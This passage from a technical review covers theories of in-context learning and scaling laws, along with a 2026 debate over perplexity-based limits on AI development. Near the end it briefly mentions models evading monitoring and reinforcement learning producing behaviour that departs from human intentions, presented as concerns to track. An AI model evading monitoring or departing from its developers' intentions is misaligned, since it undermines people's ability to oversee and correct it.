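The result that linear attention tolerates new tasks also needs qualification, because it relies on long prompts and unlimited training tasks that cover every direction equally. Yue Lu and colleagues later developed an exact theory for limited data. *Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* (2026) summarizes it using three ratios: prompt length to d, the number of distinct training tasks to d, and the number of training prompts to d².

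Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the exact theory to training and test tasks with different distributions. The error is larger when the test tasks depend on directions that carried little weight in training, and adding more distinct training tasks can then make it worse. Training on the test distribution is not always best. When distinct tasks are scarce, concentrating them in the strongest directions can reduce the error, because the model learns a few directions well instead of learning many poorly.

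To see whether this holds beyond linear attention, Letey and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLPs on 20-dimensional regression. Their measure of mismatch had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the network's error across test distributions. This is strong evidence that task alignment matters in a nonlinear network. It is weaker evidence for the details of the formula, because a much cruder measure that ignores the limits on tasks and examples reached 0.96.

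More layers may help with the missing matrix inverse. With a single input variable, the least-squares slope is the covariance of x and y in the prompt divided by the variance of x, and a single layer of linear attention cannot do that division. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports on a trained network with more than one such layer. Over 1,000 new prompts, one number in the second layer's output had a correlation of −0.99 with the least-squares prediction, so it closely tracked the prediction with the sign reversed. But those prompts came from the training distribution, and linear attention on its own only adds and multiplies, so it can approximate division over a familiar range and still go wrong on inputs of a very different size.

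Language models use softmax attention and choose among discrete tokens. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied a setting closer to this, a single attention layer on a synthetic classification task. They showed that softmax attention can carry out one step of kernel gradient descent, in which an example's influence falls off smoothly with its distance from the query. The step size also shrinks when many of the prompt's examples lie near the query. Trained layers behaved much like this construction, and softmax outperformed linear attention on difficult versions of the task. However, all the input vectors had length 1, so the result does not show whether softmax solves the problem of rescaled inputs.

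### In-context learning in language models

All of these networks were trained on prompts laid out as labelled examples. A language model acquires the ability to learn from its prompt by training on ordinary text, and the theorems do not cover that process. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) brings the theory somewhat closer to this setting by allowing for rare, extreme tasks and for sequences whose items depend on one another, as words do. Its experiments still use numerical tasks.

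The training task can change the mechanism a transformer learns. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes a transformer that developed induction heads when pretrained on copying, but not when pretrained on linear regression. Induction heads are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Text contains a lot of repetition, so a mechanism found in a regression-trained network may not be the one a language model uses.

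Researchers still disagree about whether large models do anything like gradient descent on their prompts. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, calls the idea that each layer implements one step of gradient descent "still-debated". *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the theory as unsettled even for the types of function where in-context learning reportedly works.

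The one-step rule averages over the examples, so their order cannot affect its prediction. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that in-context learning and gradient descent differ in their sensitivity to order. The two also changed the output probabilities of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, in different ways. Shen and colleagues objected that earlier experiments had trained models explicitly for in-context learning, and the same objection applies to the theorems above. But they compared in-context learning with gradient descent on the language model itself, so their results do not rule out a regression-like computation inside the network.

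In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia models on patterns of random tokens. In one task, each example was a short random sequence followed by the token from a particular position, such as the second, and the model had to give the token from the same position in a new sequence. The models could follow such patterns, which they are unlikely to have memorized, but they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens. An algorithm that only copied the second item would work equally well on any token, and the regression rule has nothing that corresponds to how familiar an input is. Pythia and LLaMA-7B both date from 2023 and are small by current standards, so the effects may differ in size in newer models.

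*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports a broader test, covering four language models, nine families of formal tasks and prompts with up to 100 examples. De Wynter argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, as it would in regression, and with many examples the choice of model and the style of the prompt made little difference. However, accuracy varied between formally similar tasks and was sensitive to changes in the data distribution, especially when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. This sensitivity resembles the behavior described by the covariate-shift theorem, but it is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because many learning methods fail on unfamiliar data.

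Language models can also use information that the regression account leaves out. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) compares them with standard supervised methods on 20 numerical datasets. With five examples, the language models explained more of the variation on 17 of the 20. With 100 examples, the difference was close to zero on most datasets. The paper attributes the early advantage to the names of the variables, which least squares ignores. The names alone were not much use, since with no examples the squared correlation between the models' predictions and the true values was only 0.107. The starting point β in Zhang, Wu and Bartlett's block is also a form of prior knowledge, but it is a single vector used for every task, while a language model would have to select suitable knowledge based on the wording of the prompt.

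## Deriving scaling laws, and the step from error to capabilities

Language models acquired abilities such as in-context learning as developers made them larger and trained them on more text. Developers choose those sizes partly with scaling laws, which are formulas for how test error falls as model size, data or compute grows. The usual form is

test error ≈ E + c₁/M^α + c₂/N^β,

where M is the number of weights, N is the number of training examples (tokens, for a language model) and E is the error that remains however large both become. Researchers find the constants by training models of many sizes and fitting the formula to the results.

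Lin, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* that this formula conflicts with classical statistics. Classical theory splits the error above E into three parts. Approximation error arises because a model with few weights cannot represent the truth, and it shrinks as M grows. Bias arises because training on limited data stops short of the best available weights, and it shrinks as N grows. Variance arises from the noise in the particular sample. It also shrinks as N grows, but it increases with M, because a model with more weights can fit more of the noise. For a fixed amount of data, classical theory therefore predicts that models eventually get worse as they get bigger. The fitted formula has no term that increases with M, so it predicts that a bigger model is always better.

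### A provable scaling law

Lin and colleagues resolved the conflict in a stylized model. The inputs have infinitely many components, and their spectrum follows a power law, with λᵢ = i^(−a) for some a above 1. The true weights are random and, on average, equally large in every direction, and the noise in the labels has variance 1. A model of size M receives M random mixtures of the input's components and has one weight for each, so raising M is the linear counterpart of building a bigger network. Stochastic gradient descent sees each of N examples once, and its step size halves at regular intervals. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the reducible error, meaning everything above the noise, is

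M^(−(a−1)) + N^(−(a−1)/a).

This is both an upper and a lower bound, and it holds for every M and N.

Both terms measure the signal that the model misses. Direction i contributes about i^(−a) to the variance of the labels. A model with M weights can capture roughly the M strongest directions, and the weaker ones together contribute about M^(−(a−1)). Training adds a second cutoff because gradient descent moves slowly in weak directions. N steps hardly change the weights in directions whose eigenvalue is well below 1/N. With this spectrum, those are the directions beyond number N^(1/a), and together they contribute about N^(−(a−1)/a).

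The same cutoff limits the variance. Each direction the algorithm learns adds about 1/N to the variance, and it learns only about N^(1/a) directions, or M if that is smaller, so the variance is about min(M, N^(1/a))/N. If a is 2 and there are 10,000 examples, the algorithm learns about 100 directions. The signal it misses is about 1/100, and the variance is about 100/10,000, which is also 1/100. These figures are the same for a model with 1,000 weights and one with a million. Estimating the variance by counting weights would have given 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, for the smaller model.

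Lin and colleagues describe the variance as strictly smaller in order than the other errors. Their formula supports a slightly weaker statement, since the variance and the missed signal are equal in this example. For large models, the variance no longer depends on M and shrinks with N at the same rate as the bias, so it is absorbed into c₂ and has no separate term in the fitted law. The underlying cause is the implicit regularization of one-pass training.

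In simulations, the fitted exponents came close to the predictions. For a = 2, Lin and colleagues measured 1.07 for model size and 0.49 for data, against predictions of 1 and 0.5. For a = 1.5, they measured 0.54 and 0.34, against 0.5 and 0.33. However, if the true weights are smaller in the weak directions, which makes the problem easier, the variance can become the largest term unless the step size is suitably reduced.

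The form of the law also depends on the spectrum. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/(i ln²(i+1)), which is slow enough to permit benign overfitting, the reducible error shrinks only as 1/ln M + 1/ln N. Going from a million weights and examples to a trillion of each would only halve it. Power-law spectra produce the familiar scaling laws but rule out benign overfitting. So in linear regression, neither of these infinite spectra produces both.

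Lin and colleagues conjecture that language models follow clean scaling laws for the same reason their regression model does, which is that so few passes through the data leave little opportunity to fit noise. When Muennighoff and colleagues studied up to seven passes in 2023, the usual formula no longer fitted and they proposed a more complicated one. This is at best suggestive evidence for the conjecture, because language models aren't linear and Lin and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result holds for Adam, an optimizer that language model developers commonly use.

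### Dividing a compute budget

The cost of training is roughly proportional to MN, because each of N examples requires a calculation with all M weights. For a = 2, the best split of a fixed compute budget C minimizes 1/M + 1/√N subject to MN = C. If one term is much larger than the other, shifting compute to reduce it lowers the total, so the two terms are about equal at the best split, and N grows as M². C is then proportional to M³, so M grows as C^(1/3), N grows as C^(2/3), and the error falls as C^(−1/3). With a thousand times the compute, the best split uses ten times as many weights and a hundred times as many examples, and the reducible error falls to a tenth. Raising both by a factor of about 32 instead would cut the data term by a factor of only 5.6.

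The best split is more even for language models. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that α was about 0.34 and β about 0.28. With a thousand times as much compute, the same calculation then gives about 23 times as many weights and 44 times as many tokens. A 2024 revision by Besiroglu and colleagues put the exponents at 0.35 and 0.37, which gives about 35 times as many weights and 29 times as many tokens. In both cases the reducible loss falls by a factor of about 3, far less than in the regression example. Both estimates predate the current generation of models.

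These figures allow a rough check on the theory. In the theorem, a single number a fixes both exponents, with α = a − 1 and β = (a − 1)/a. If α is 0.34, then a is 1.34 and β should be about 0.25, close to the 2022 estimate of 0.28. With the revised α of 0.35, β should be about 0.26, but the revised estimate is 0.37. Allowing the true weights to vary in size between directions doesn't explain the difference, because β still can't exceed α/(1 + α). The agreement with the 2022 figures may therefore be a coincidence.

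### More than one pass

One-pass scaling laws assume an endless supply of new data. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) studies the same regression model when the algorithm reuses its examples over several passes. Earlier work had shown that, for one class of regression problems, a single pass wastes data and several passes can achieve the best possible rate.

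The cutoff argument explains where the gain comes from. Suppose that a is still 2 and the model is large enough for its size not to matter, but the signal reaches further into the weak directions, with direction i contributing i^(−1.5) to the variance of the labels instead of i^(−2). One pass through a million examples learns about 1,000 directions. The missed signal is about 0.032 and the variance only 0.001, so the algorithm has stopped too soon. After 100 passes it has learned about 10,000 directions, and both errors are about 0.01. After 10,000 passes the missed signal is smaller still, but the variance has grown to about 0.1.

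Reuse has a limit because extra passes reveal more of the signal but don't average out any more noise. In this example the best number of passes grows as N^(1/3), and the error then falls as N^(−1/3) instead of N^(−1/4). This fits the conclusion in the title of *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), another analysis of linear regression. If the true weights are equally large in every direction, as in the original theorem, the two errors balance after one pass and reuse doesn't improve the rate. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) extends the theory to batches whose size changes during training. For a fixed number of updates, the batch sizes affect only the noise terms.

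### Power laws, exponents and abilities

Three claims about scaling are easy to confuse: that error follows a power law, that theory can predict the exponents before training, and that a given error implies a given capability.

The theorems support the power law, but only for linear models whose inputs already have a power-law spectrum. They show how a power law in the spectrum produces one in the error, and why variance doesn't prevent this. They don't explain why text would have such a spectrum.

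They also predict exponents if a is known. In a simulation the researcher chooses a, but a language model builds its internal representation of text during training, so there is no fixed spectrum to measure beforehand. Developers can still forecast a large model's loss without a theorem, by extrapolating a curve fitted to the losses of smaller models.

The theorems do not cover capabilities. In linear regression, predicting the label is the whole task, so the error directly measures how well the model does it. A language model's loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, and the tokens that reveal a particular ability may be rare. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem. If the model goes from failing at arithmetic to being good at it, with its probability for the right answer rising from 1% to 99%, its average loss falls by less than 0.0005 nats.

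On long tasks, small improvements in accuracy per step can look like sudden gains. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a task of 100 independent steps about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. The error per step can therefore follow a smooth scaling law while the share of completed tasks rises steeply. The number of steps in a task, and how reliable each one must be, cannot be worked out from the loss alone.

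### Perplexity as a yardstick

The link between loss and capability became a practical question in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, as a shared measure. He argues that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence gained by training a predictor on a very large body of data. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

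According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expected further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. His claimed relation between loss and capability is based on past models, not on a derivation. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four difficulties that Pachocki himself raised: perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it is far removed from evaluations that anyone could act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows its lowest possible value.

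Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper that introduced scaling laws for transformers, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems or behaving well. The figures below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

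| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Kaplan's other objections concern incentives. He argued that a company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. In an extreme case, a model that gives the letter Z zero probability has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. He also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce behaviour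 that departs from human intentions. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Loss is still informative. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. The best estimate of how much it leaves out comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on a general capability index from the log-perplexity of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) the rate of the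 best open-weight models.

If the result applied to the leading closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Closed models may have depended even less on pretraining for part of this period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was much more capable. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. A 2023 formula for predicting capability from loss would therefore have badly underestimated the models of 2025.

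### Extrapolating from tasks

Researchers can also measure what models do directly, without using the loss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that skilled people have also completed. It reports a model's time horizon, which is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

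If that rate continued for a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold, to about 270 hours. Unlike a scaling law, this extrapolation plots progress against calendar time. It includes the effects of reinforcement learning, better data and greater spending, which perplexity limits could fail to capture, but it can't separate them. It also can't be used to predict when the trend might break, because no theory connects the trend to a cause.

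A time horizon measured on one kind of task also doesn't establish what models can do on another. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, so progress on those tasks may carry over only partly to work that requires judgment.

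### Will solvable models lead to a predictive theory?

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a predictive theory, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging. Part of their case rests on problems simple enough to solve exactly and on limits, such as very large networks, in which the mathematics becomes tractable. They want first-principles calculations that use tested approximations and closely match experiments. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside trained networks) to biology. On this view, a simplified model is useful if it isolates a mechanism that persists when researchers restore the complications.

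Some of the results on simplified models support this view. Letey and colleagues' measure of task mismatch largely carried over from linear attention to a nonlinear transformer. The regression theory of scaling accurately predicts the exponents in its own simulations. Unlike a vague analogy, it also implies something about language models that could be shown to be false, namely that β cannot exceed α/(1 + α).

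There are also good reasons for scepticism. Theorists choose these models because they can solve them, so the models may not be representative. Much of the explanation also came after the observations. Researchers measured scaling laws for transformers in 2020, and Lin and colleagues derived one for linear regression in 2024. In the only check available here, the revised language-model exponents fit the theory badly.

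The gap is widest for capabilities. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on OpenAI's chart, wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Even with a more accurate theory of loss, theorists would still have to identify which computations a network learns as its loss falls, and which tasks those computations make possible. Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect learning mechanics and interpretability to support each other, and this problem is where that support would be most needed. A convincing test would be to correctly predict, before training, which tasks a model will be able to do at a particular loss.
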